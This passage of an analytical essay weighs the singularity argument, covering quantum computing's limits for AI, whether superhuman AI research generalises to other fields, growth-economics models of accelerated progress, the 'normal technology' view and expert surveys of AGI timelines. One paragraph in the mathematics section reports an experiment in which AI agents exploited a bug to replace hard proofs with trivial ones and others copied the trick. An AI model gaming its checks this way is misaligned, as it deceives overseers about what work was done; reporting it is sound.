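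Eisert and Preskill suggest a more direct connection. AI already predicts the properties of many materials, but it does poorly where electrons interact strongly, partly because it has few examples to learn from. Future quantum computers could generate those examples, and classical AI could then predict the properties of materials that nobody has yet made. The loading and readout problems would be far less serious because the quantum computer would produce only a modest amount of valuable data and ordinary chips would do the learning.

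The benefit would be narrow at first. Classical methods already handle much of chemistry well, and Eisert and Preskill describe the part that needs quantum computers as relatively small. They expect early results to interest scientists more than companies. Schiffer notes that analyzing one key molecule in biological nitrogen fixation would require hundreds of logical qubits. Even after a quantum computer had predicted a new material, someone would still have to turn it into a working chip and build factories to produce it. Quantum computing therefore would not relieve a shortage of computing power within a few years.

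### The machines of late 2026

Hardware has improved quickly. In November 2026, a team from IBM and the University of Chicago reported a calculation with 70 logical qubits. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that encoding the qubits cut the error rate to about a tenth of the physical error rate. The calculation included 2,415 logical operations on pairs of qubits and 468 T gates, which are particularly resource-intensive operations. The team says that no classical computer could practically reproduce the result, though they could still check it statistically. The task, sampling from a hard circuit, has no commercial use, and the team chose it because it is difficult for classical computers.

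The same month, Quantinuum reported a record-low failure rate of five in a million on its Helios processor. Hughes (2026) reports in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* that useful machines may therefore need far fewer physical qubits than people had thought. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not on the company's team, told reporters that a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful work with "less than a million physical qubits".

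These are real advances, but Eisert and Preskill estimate that a broadly useful quantum computer will have to perform about 10¹² operations in one calculation, about 400 million times the number of two-qubit operations in the IBM experiment. Even if only five in a million operations failed, the calculation would contain about five million failures. One run of the training method that Wolf and colleagues studied would be longer still, with around 10¹⁸ T gates at the sizes where it breaks even.

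Companies have published ambitious plans, which serve partly to attract customers and investors. IBM aims to launch a processor with 200 logical qubits in 2029 (Horsey, 2026, *IBM Targets a 200-Logical-Qubit Processor for 2029 Launch*). Amazon's cloud division and the start-up QuEra have set out a path to fault-tolerant quantum computing within two years (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*). In 2022, Schiffer found that Google and IonQ were both aiming for about 1,000 logical qubits around 2030, while an extrapolation of past progress did not give even odds of reaching that number until the 2040s. The results of 2026 make the extrapolation look somewhat pessimistic, though 70 logical qubits in a single demonstration are still far from 1,000 in routine use.

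For AI, the speed of quantum computers may matter more than their number of qubits. Many of the proposed algorithms need only about log N logical qubits for a problem of size N, so a few hundred would be enough to represent enormous problems. Gundlach and colleagues found that faster growth in the number of qubits hardly changed their forecasts, because most of the algorithms were limited by running time before they were limited by qubits. Trapped ions, which Quantinuum uses, make fewer errors than superconducting circuits, but their two-qubit gates take tens of microseconds rather than tens of nanoseconds. A company could therefore meet all its published targets without making quantum computers any more useful for training neural networks.

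### Whether the singularity argument needs quantum computers

The main calculations about an intelligence explosion, by Chan and colleagues, Cotra, Tadepalli, and Cunningham and colleagues, are all based on ordinary AI chips, not quantum computers. Replacing those chips with quantum computers in any of these models would worsen the result, because a dollar would buy less useful computation.

The forecast dates also don't fit the schedule for quantum computing. Musk forecasts AI smarter than any human by the end of 2027, and Hassabis expects AGI around 2030. IBM plans to have 200 logical qubits in 2029. If either man is right, AI will have reached the level he predicts on classical hardware.

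The argument does not depend on quantum computers, and it is stronger without them. Its third premise is that computing power will not hold the loop back. People can defend this by arguing that software will improve fast enough on existing chips, or that companies will build new chips fast enough, and both claims are at least plausible. Relying on quantum computers instead means assuming much faster hardware, a practical way to load data and read out results, and a training algorithm that nobody has yet found.

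Quantum computing could matter more if the singularity is slow to arrive. Gundlach and colleagues mention that progress in AI chips may stall in the 2030s, which would give quantum computers time to catch up, although optical or brain-inspired classical chips might fill the gap first. Working quantum computers would also let researchers test quantum algorithms by trial and error, which could lead to methods nobody can now foresee. Advanced AI might discover such methods itself, but an AI able to do that would already have become very good at research without a quantum computer.

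## Whether a superhuman AI researcher would become superhuman at everything

Suppose self-improvement gives an AI company what forecasters call a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), meaning that the company would rather keep only its automated researchers than the best human team without AI. The fourth premise of the singularity argument holds that skill at AI research carries over to everything else. The premise requires that SAR lead to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that TED-AI then change the world quickly. Either step could fail without the other. AI might advance quickly in software but stay mediocre at running a court case, or it might master every profession but take years to come into use in hospitals and construction.

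### How better AI research could help everywhere

AI researchers mostly work on general methods. Language models learned to translate, write programs and answer legal questions through the same training procedure, so a better procedure tends to improve all of these skills at once. A superhuman AI researcher that found more efficient ways for AI to learn could therefore improve AI in fields that the researcher itself knew little about.

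*From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describes four routes by which AI might go beyond human level. Developers could keep scaling up models, data and chips. They could find a new paradigm, such as a design that learns from far less data. Many AI agents could work together as a company does, and achieve more than any one of them. Or AI could improve itself recursively. A superhuman AI researcher would contribute to several of these at once, because AI researchers look for new paradigms and for more efficient algorithms, which get more out of existing chips.

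Their definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets a higher standard than TED-AI. An ASI has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it has to finish perhaps ten times sooner. AI that only equaled human experts in every field would not qualify. They think millions of fast copies of a human-level system might meet the standard even if no single copy were a genius, but how well such groups would cooperate, and on which problems, is an open question.

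Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles to the four routes: a shortage of good data, the money and natural resources required, limits of neural networks, the growing difficulty of research, dependence on human concepts, the lack of good tests for superhuman ability, and deliberate slowdown by governments or the public. They suggest what might overcome each obstacle, but don't claim to know whether it will.

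Genewein and colleagues call the dependence on human concepts the abstraction barrier, and it is most directly relevant to the first step. Alexander Lerchner, one of the team, suggests that models trained on human writing can recombine the ideas in it but can't form new basic concepts from raw observation. The team thinks it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but limited to what people knew before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity.

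That is probably right, but no person alive in 1650 could have done it either. It took many people centuries of work with instruments and experiments. The thought experiment is better evidence that science needs evidence from the world than that AI lacks a human faculty. TED-AI is also a less demanding standard, because most top experts spend their careers applying concepts others invented.

### Data from outside AI research

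The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that gives TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research. Tadepalli objects that people with longer timelines dispute exactly this step. AI research produces data about AI, such as which training method gives the lowest error, but not about how patients respond to a drug or why a merger failed. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed therefore doesn't show whether the step to TED-AI is easy.

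He also finds it plausible that "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, will hold AI back, though he adds that he hasn't thought about this enough to join the debate. The later stages of training reward successful attempts, and if no program can check whether an attempt succeeded, people have to grade it. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a confident bad answer can fool the graders. Genewein and colleagues describe a related "evaluation problem", which is that nobody has a fast, reliable way to score general ability once it exceeds the scorers' own.

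One reply is that companies can buy the missing data. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a LessWrong post by invertedpassion (2026), describes a $10 billion industry that divides the economy into sectors and subsectors and hires experts to build practice tasks for each. For example, an expert on cross-border leveraged buyouts designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments, and AI agents can help produce them faster, for instance by helping to interview the expert.

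This answers only part of the objection. The data exist, but they come from specialists outside the laboratory, field by field, and a SAR can't generate them through more reasoning. Experts can make a fuzzy task checkable only to the extent that they can write down what good work looks like. Even invertedpassion, who believes a crude form of self-improvement has begun, expects the result to be "jagged", or much better at some things than at others.

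Another reply is that better methods might need less data. A trainee surgeon becomes competent after hundreds of operations, not millions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. This figure measures computation, not data, and it depends on a guess about how large a model would have to be to equal a person. Still, the human brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible. If a SAR found a method that learned as much from each example as a person does, the data objection would be much weaker. The dispute over the first step is therefore largely about whether researchers can discover such a method by experimenting on AI alone.

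### Mathematics and drug trials

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) suggests in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people only have to confirm that the opening definitions and the final statement mean what they should. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

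Here AI surpassed the best human experts in mathematics before anyone had built a SAR. Only months earlier, AI agents left to do AI research by themselves had produced two papers that reviewers rejected. The advance in mathematics therefore didn't depend on solving AI research first. The likelier explanation is that proofs are easy to check, so a model can practise on them and have thousands of attempts reliably checked each day.

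That is mixed evidence for the first step. It shows that AI's highest abilities aren't confined to coding and machine learning, but it also suggests that they spread only to fields where answers are easy to check. Even in mathematics, the check can fail. Genewein and colleagues recount an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

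Drug development is close to the opposite case. AI has already transformed one part of it, the prediction of protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million of them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. But researchers can't tell from a protein's structure whether a drug will help patients. They have to give the drug to people and wait. If a trial follows patients for three years, a model gets feedback from it only after three years. Running a thousand trials at once would produce more feedback, but wouldn't produce it any sooner.

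Human experts in medicine have to wait for the same trials, so slow trials don't imply that AI will need decades to become a top expert in the field. To count as TED-AI, a system only has to judge drug candidates and design trials as well as the best people do with the same evidence. Slow trials do make this first step harder, because they make it harder to train that judgment. They matter far more for the second step, since even a perfect judge of drugs can't cure anybody with a drug that hasn't been through its trials.

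### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the best-known quantitative argument for the second step. They start from the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human scientists together. This assumes something close to the first step, which they think is fairly likely within years. They then ask how fast the world's total research effort would grow.

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. One estimate of the growth in AI research effort multiplies two trends. The computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, even if each one became no more capable.

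More effort doesn't bring progress in proportion, so they use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = αS^λ / A^β,

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If S grows by 4 percent a year, technology settles into growth of 1.25 percent a year, which is their baseline for normal progress.

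For technology to immediately advance ten times as fast, S has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To hold that pace for a decade while ideas get harder to find, S then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by another 29. A century of progress in a decade therefore takes about 600 times the research effort.

| | Growth in research effort per year | Over ten years |
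|---|---|---|
| Human researchers alone | 4 percent | 1.5-fold |
| Needed for a century in a decade | about twofold | 600-fold or more |
| AI, conservative scenario | fivefold | 10 million-fold |
| AI, aggressive scenario | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. It still exceeds the threshold by a factor of more than 10,000, and the equation gives about 300 years of progress. With a margin that large, most disagreements over the exact growth rates hardly matter.

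The form of the equation matters much more. It treats AI thinking as a full substitute for everything human researchers do, including laboratory work. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and, in a footnote that credits the point to Phil Trammell, try a version in which experiments that must run one after another make up a growing share of the remaining work. The pace of progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. With a 10 million-fold increase in effort, technology grows by 19.6 percent a year by the end of the decade, about 13 times the baseline for this version. If effort climbs steadily to that level, the average pace over the decade is only about seven times the baseline, which amounts to some 70 years of progress, and this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear on these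 assumptions.

Seventy years of progress in ten would still be extraordinary. Whether even this is realistic depends on how much research can be done without slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could reanalyze old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most informative trial. Companies would also have strong reasons to run many more experiments, at first with people moved from other work and later with robots.

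These replies are good for materials science and robotics but weaker for medicine. If designing a drug takes three years and testing it takes seven, an AI that made the design instant would cut the total from ten years to seven. Many more drugs could be tested at the same time, given enough clinics and volunteers, but a decade would have room for only one full round of testing, and a drug that built on its results would arrive in year 14. A century at the normal pace has room for about ten rounds of design and testing.

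MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that a century of progress in a decade is an average across fields, so medicine could stand still if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. That is arithmetically correct, but it makes the claim less impressive. They take their baseline from productivity growth in the whole economy, and a theorem adds nothing to productivity until somebody uses it. A hundred years of mathematical progress in ten would leave most people's lives much the same, at least for a while.

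### AI as a normal technology

The main alternative is the view that AI is a "normal technology". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who were both at Princeton University, introduced it in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They mean that AI will affect society as earlier inventions such as electricity and the internet did, through products that people gradually learn to use and organizations that slowly adapt to them. The name misleads people, so *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

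Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published the latest statement of this view on 10 November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to bring broad benefits, but argue that the pace of change in society will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change" more than by what AI can do. They call the opposing view technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside, and cite AI executives' talk of a century's progress in a few years as an example.

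MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves give a small example of such an obstacle. In 2020, despite the urgency of the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. MacAskill and Moorhouse find institutional delay alarming because technology would advance faster than the people who have to govern it could respond, while Kapoor and colleagues see this kind of delay as a large part of why the technology won't transform society so fast.

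Narayanan's favorite evidence comes from software, where drug trials and building permits don't slow progress. In a note posted in September, he points out that many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. These teams ship somewhat faster, but output has not exploded as people had expected. They also still need the engineers whom AI was expected to make obsolete, and it is unclear whether users are any better off. He expects the same in other fields, with AI taking over the tasks people can specify and people keeping the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize but still essential.

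The software case is strong evidence about today's AI but weaker evidence about TED-AI, because the work in between is largely cognitive, and TED-AI would by definition do nearly all cognitive work as well as the best people. If AI can't learn that work, the first step fails and the second can't begin. Narayanan's argument from software is therefore much the same objection as Tadepalli's worry about fuzzy tasks. The remaining objections to the second step concern limits that even a perfect expert would face, such as physical experiments, laws, and the time people take to trust something new.

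In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. That is a large exception, since the singularity argument predicts recursive self-improvement. But he also argued that no milestone inside a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

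Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs for a fixed job keep falling by three-quarters each year, AI work that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. AI could then greatly change offices, software and science even if it never became smarter than the models of 2026. Cheaper AI would also be easier to adopt, though adoption could still require changing laws and retraining professionals.

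### Direction, speed and scale

Williams, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate its own development, this will quickly produce AI that outdoes the best people at virtually everything, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. He thinks the strongest skeptical arguments show at most that the speed and scale are wrong.

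Most of the people in this dispute disagree about the pace of change more than its direction. Tadepalli accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that TED-AI will follow in 2027. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will transform society but expect institutions to set the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics to move much faster than drug development. Lerchner comes closest to disputing the direction, because the abstraction barrier Lerchner proposes would stop any single system from going far beyond human ideas. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of systems might still do so.

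Williams rightly concludes that skeptics should take the believers seriously. But agreement on direction supports the singularity argument less than it seems to, because the argument's fifth premise requires everything to happen within a few years.

Present-day evidence can't settle the matter because both sides expect the economy to change slowly before TED-AI arrives, but some observations could tell the two views apart sooner. To test the first step, evaluators could pick a field for which no company had bought training data, and have experts grade AI's work without knowing who did it. If each new model improved in that field about as fast as in coding, general methods would be driving the gains. If AI improved only where companies had bought expert-made tasks, Tadepalli's objection would look right.

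Narayanan has made a prediction about the second step that may be testable fairly soon. He expects no sudden change as the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rises from August's 26 percent toward 100. If the share gets close to 100 and the people still involved prove dispensable, his account of the work in between is wrong. Outside AI labs, the measure to watch is the wait between a promising drug candidate and an approved treatment. MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies imply that abundant AI labor would shorten that entire wait through simulations and better trials. On the normal-technology view, design could take almost no time while testing and approval still took nearly as long as before.

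## What surveys of researchers and forecasters expect

The fifth premise of the singularity argument is that AI will take over research, speed itself up and master every other field within a few years. Several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters when they expect something of this kind. Most answers put human-level AI decades away, although the dates have moved closer. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the largest survey of timelines, two questions about nearly the same event produced dates 69 years apart.

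### How a survey turns opinions into a date

That survey is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It emailed 20,066 of them, and 1,607 messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15 percent) answered at least one question. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 because a trial with two small groups, one paid and one unpaid, had shown that payment brought in more answers.

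A 15% response rate is normal for an expert survey of this size, but it leaves plenty of room for bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to prevent this by revealing little about the subject in their invitation, as they explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the survey. They found that most groups responded at similar rates, but highly cited researchers were about a third less likely to take part.

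Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This suggests that enthusiasts and campaigners did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

Each respondent supplied three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of them named the number of years until human-level AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. A program then fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. In this kind of curve, the chance that the event happens at about t years from now is proportional to

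t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ),

where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. Two adjustable numbers usually can't match three answers exactly, so the program picks the closest fit. AI Impacts then averaged everyone's curves and reported the year in which the average passed 50 percent.

The year when the respondents' average probability reaches 50 percent may not match anyone's view, and it isn't the middle respondent's answer, although people often call it the median forecast. Suppose one researcher is sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, and another is sure that it will arrive between 2080 and 2100. The average of their probabilities reaches 50 percent in 2040 and stays there until 2080, even though the first researcher sees a 100 percent chance that it will arrive by 2060 and the second sees no chance.

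The method also can't record the opinion that human-level AI may never come, because it uses gamma distributions, which all approach 100 percent over time.

### 2047 or 2116

AI Impacts asked its main question in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They concern what is feasible rather than what companies have adopted.

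In October 2023, the averaged answers gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. They gave FAOL a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance only by 2116. AI Impacts and its collaborators had put almost identical questions to researchers twice before:

| Year of survey | 50 percent chance of HLMI | 50 percent chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
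| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. AI Impacts asked each respondent only one of the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce the gap. But the groups were random samples of the same researchers, so their averages should have been close.

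Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the reason, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. People who got the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while people who got the FAOL question did not. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

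That exercise seems the more likely explanation. Someone who reads "every task" may picture ordinary office tasks, but respondents who have just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will give a date for that job. The assumption about disruption could explain a seventy-year gap only if researchers thought a collapse of science was very likely. But the two versions of the question differ in both ways, so the results can't show how much each difference matters.

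Forecasts for the same event also varied with the form of the answer requested. Respondents who named years for given probabilities put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those who gave probabilities for a given number of years put even odds 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues also used an indirect method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median answer implied human-level performance in that area after 19 years.

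Anyone who quotes these surveys should therefore check the definition first, because even specialists can get it wrong. The 2026 review of forecasting methods gives the 69-year gap correctly but defines HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey and describes a much easier goal than doing every task better and more cheaply.

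The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran that older survey in 2012 and 2013, and their respondents typically put the date for even odds between 2040 and 2050. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which used a different definition, the date was 2060. Researchers' expected dates hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

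The change in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more trustworthy than either date, because AI Impacts kept the wording the same. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. Even the version of the question that drew later forecasts gave a wait of 34 years, which is shorter than the combined answers of 2022.

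### The job of an AI researcher

The first premise of the singularity argument concerns only one of these occupations, AI researcher. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent in 2023 saw a 5 percent chance of AI being able to do this job by 2033.

This is hard to reconcile with a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027, since a machine that does every task better than people would also be better at AI research. The 5 percent is the median answer, while the 10 percent comes from an averaged curve, which a confident minority can raise. If one researcher in ten was certain that HLMI would exist by 2027 and the others ruled it out, the average would still be 10 percent. But the FAOL exercise, which included this question, probably lowered the figure for AI researchers too.

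Of the four occupations in the survey, only AI researcher had an earlier expected date of automation in 2023 than in 2016. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had moved later. So researchers had begun to see their own work as more exposed than before, but they still thought it very unlikely that AI would take it over within ten years.

### What would follow human-level AI

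AI Impacts also asked what would happen after human-level AI, which is not itself a singularity. Each participant got one of three questions, and about 300 people answered each one.

One question set out an argument close to the second premise. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, the argument runs, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. Respondents judged how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

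| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9 percent |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20 percent |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24 percent |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24 percent |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23 percent |

Grace and colleagues report a median answer of "about even chance", but more respondents doubted the argument than favored it. 47 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, while only 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely. The wording also makes the argument easy to agree with, because it claims only that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster. A researcher can accept that without expecting it to happen.

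For the other two questions, respondents gave probabilities, assuming that HLMI will exist at some point. The median probability that global technological progress would increase dramatically, for example tenfold, was 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

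Respondents generally expected a slow takeoff. Most thought that human-level machines would eventually transform technology, but few expected this to happen at once. They were more confident of faster progress than of superintelligence, even though the question defined superintelligence broadly. The definition included machines that were vastly cheaper than people, so an enormous number of cheap systems with only human ability would have qualified.

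These researchers gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10 percent chance that vastly superhuman machines would follow within two years. Multiplying the two puts the chance of the fastest singularity scenario at roughly 1 percent. That is probably somewhat too low, because the people who expected HLMI earliest may also have expected the quickest takeoff, but even a strong link between the two beliefs would not make that outcome likely.

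Opinion on this point also barely changed between 2016 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report the same medians for all three questions in both years, except that the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI rose from 50 to 60 percent. Researchers came to expect HLMI a good deal sooner, but they did not become much more likely to expect an intelligence explosion after it.

### Surveys of researchers since 2023

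All of these figures come from answers given three years ago, before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies and before METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they had been. Many respondents would surely give different dates today, but no later survey on a similar scale appears to have repeated the timeline questions, so nobody knows how much the dates would change.

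Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a later survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries one open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats are not the main worry for most of them. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

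The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance when asked for a number and still name misinformation or job losses when asked for the biggest worry. People answer an open question with what is already on their minds, while a request for a probability makes them consider something they might never have brought up. This is as true of intelligence explosions as of extinction. The London team did not collect dates, and it valued the answers as evidence of current concerns rather than as predictions.

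A survey from autumn 2026 suggests that support for slowing AI has grown among researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 percent chose a slower one. The questions are too different for a precise comparison. The newer figure is also weak evidence about timelines, because people can want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to any date. Sandle's article appeared on 7 November, two days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the researchers almost certainly answered before they could have read the assessment.

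### The forecasting panel of 2026

The most recent forecast dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. The institute sends the same people new questions about every month, so it can see how their opinions change.

LEAP's "experts" are a much more mixed group than the AI Impacts respondents. *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 of them: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The wave also included 58 superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public. Economists and policy researchers may understand better than engineers how technology spreads through an economy, but they have less direct experience of building AI.

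The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI in this survey, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

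In most respects this is an easier goal than HLMI. A system could qualify even if it couldn't do physical work, failed at a tenth of office tasks, and cost more than the people it outperformed. It is harder in one respect, because the system has to beat very good professionals. A footnote to the same announcement describes AGI more strictly, as a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Progressing from the level of a very good lawyer to that of the best lawyer alive could take AI several years.

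The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

People can easily misread the year 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. It applies only to the 80 percent of cases in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two sets of answers gives the overall chances:

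| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent |

On these figures, the overall chance would pass 50 percent around 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but it shows that the experts are several years more cautious than the headline date suggests. It is also a fairer date to compare with the 2047 from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had no such condition because the survey's curves assumed that HLMI would come eventually.

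It is still puzzling that in spring 2026, after two and a half years of rapid progress, a panel of experts gave a later date than AI researchers had given in 2023, even though the panel was asked about a mostly easier goal. Perhaps economists and policy researchers are more cautious than AI researchers, or perhaps the detailed definition made people think of obstacles, as the list of occupations seems to have done in the FAOL question. Experts as a whole probably haven't become less impressed by AI, because the panel's other answers suggest the opposite.

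### Predicting what a panel will agree on

The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's own panelists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen, rather than asking directly when AGI would exist. Counting the panel's votes would settle this question even if people never agree on whether AGI exists.

The drawback is that panelists must also guess when other people will agree that AGI has arrived. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks colleagues will argue until 2038 over whether it has arrived, should answer 2038. A delay of a few years matters little to a forecast of 2050, but it could matter more than anything else in the question when assessing the claim that AGI is one or two years away.

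*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports LEAP's first wave, in which the same format caused confusion. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days and weeks. Participants then predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted 23 percent for the rapid scenario. The institute first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and changed the wording after readers objected.

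The readers were right to object. An expert who is certain that a quarter of the panel will always be overexcited should answer 25 percent, even if that expert sees no chance of rapid progress. The average may still fairly reflect what people believe, but nobody can confidently convert it into a probability.

### Expected impact

Another part of Wave 8 is more directly relevant to a singularity. The statistician Nate Silver proposed a "Technological Richter Scale", which ranks technologies by how much they change society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for technologies of the epoch, which bring changes as large as the rise of humans.

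On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at Level 8 in 2040, a 24 percent chance of Level 9 and an 11 percent chance of Level 10. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, with 8.5 percent for Level 10. Most accounts of the singularity describe a change on the scale of Level 10, so the panel's Level 10 forecasts, roughly 10 percent, are its closest estimate of the chance of a singularity by 2040.

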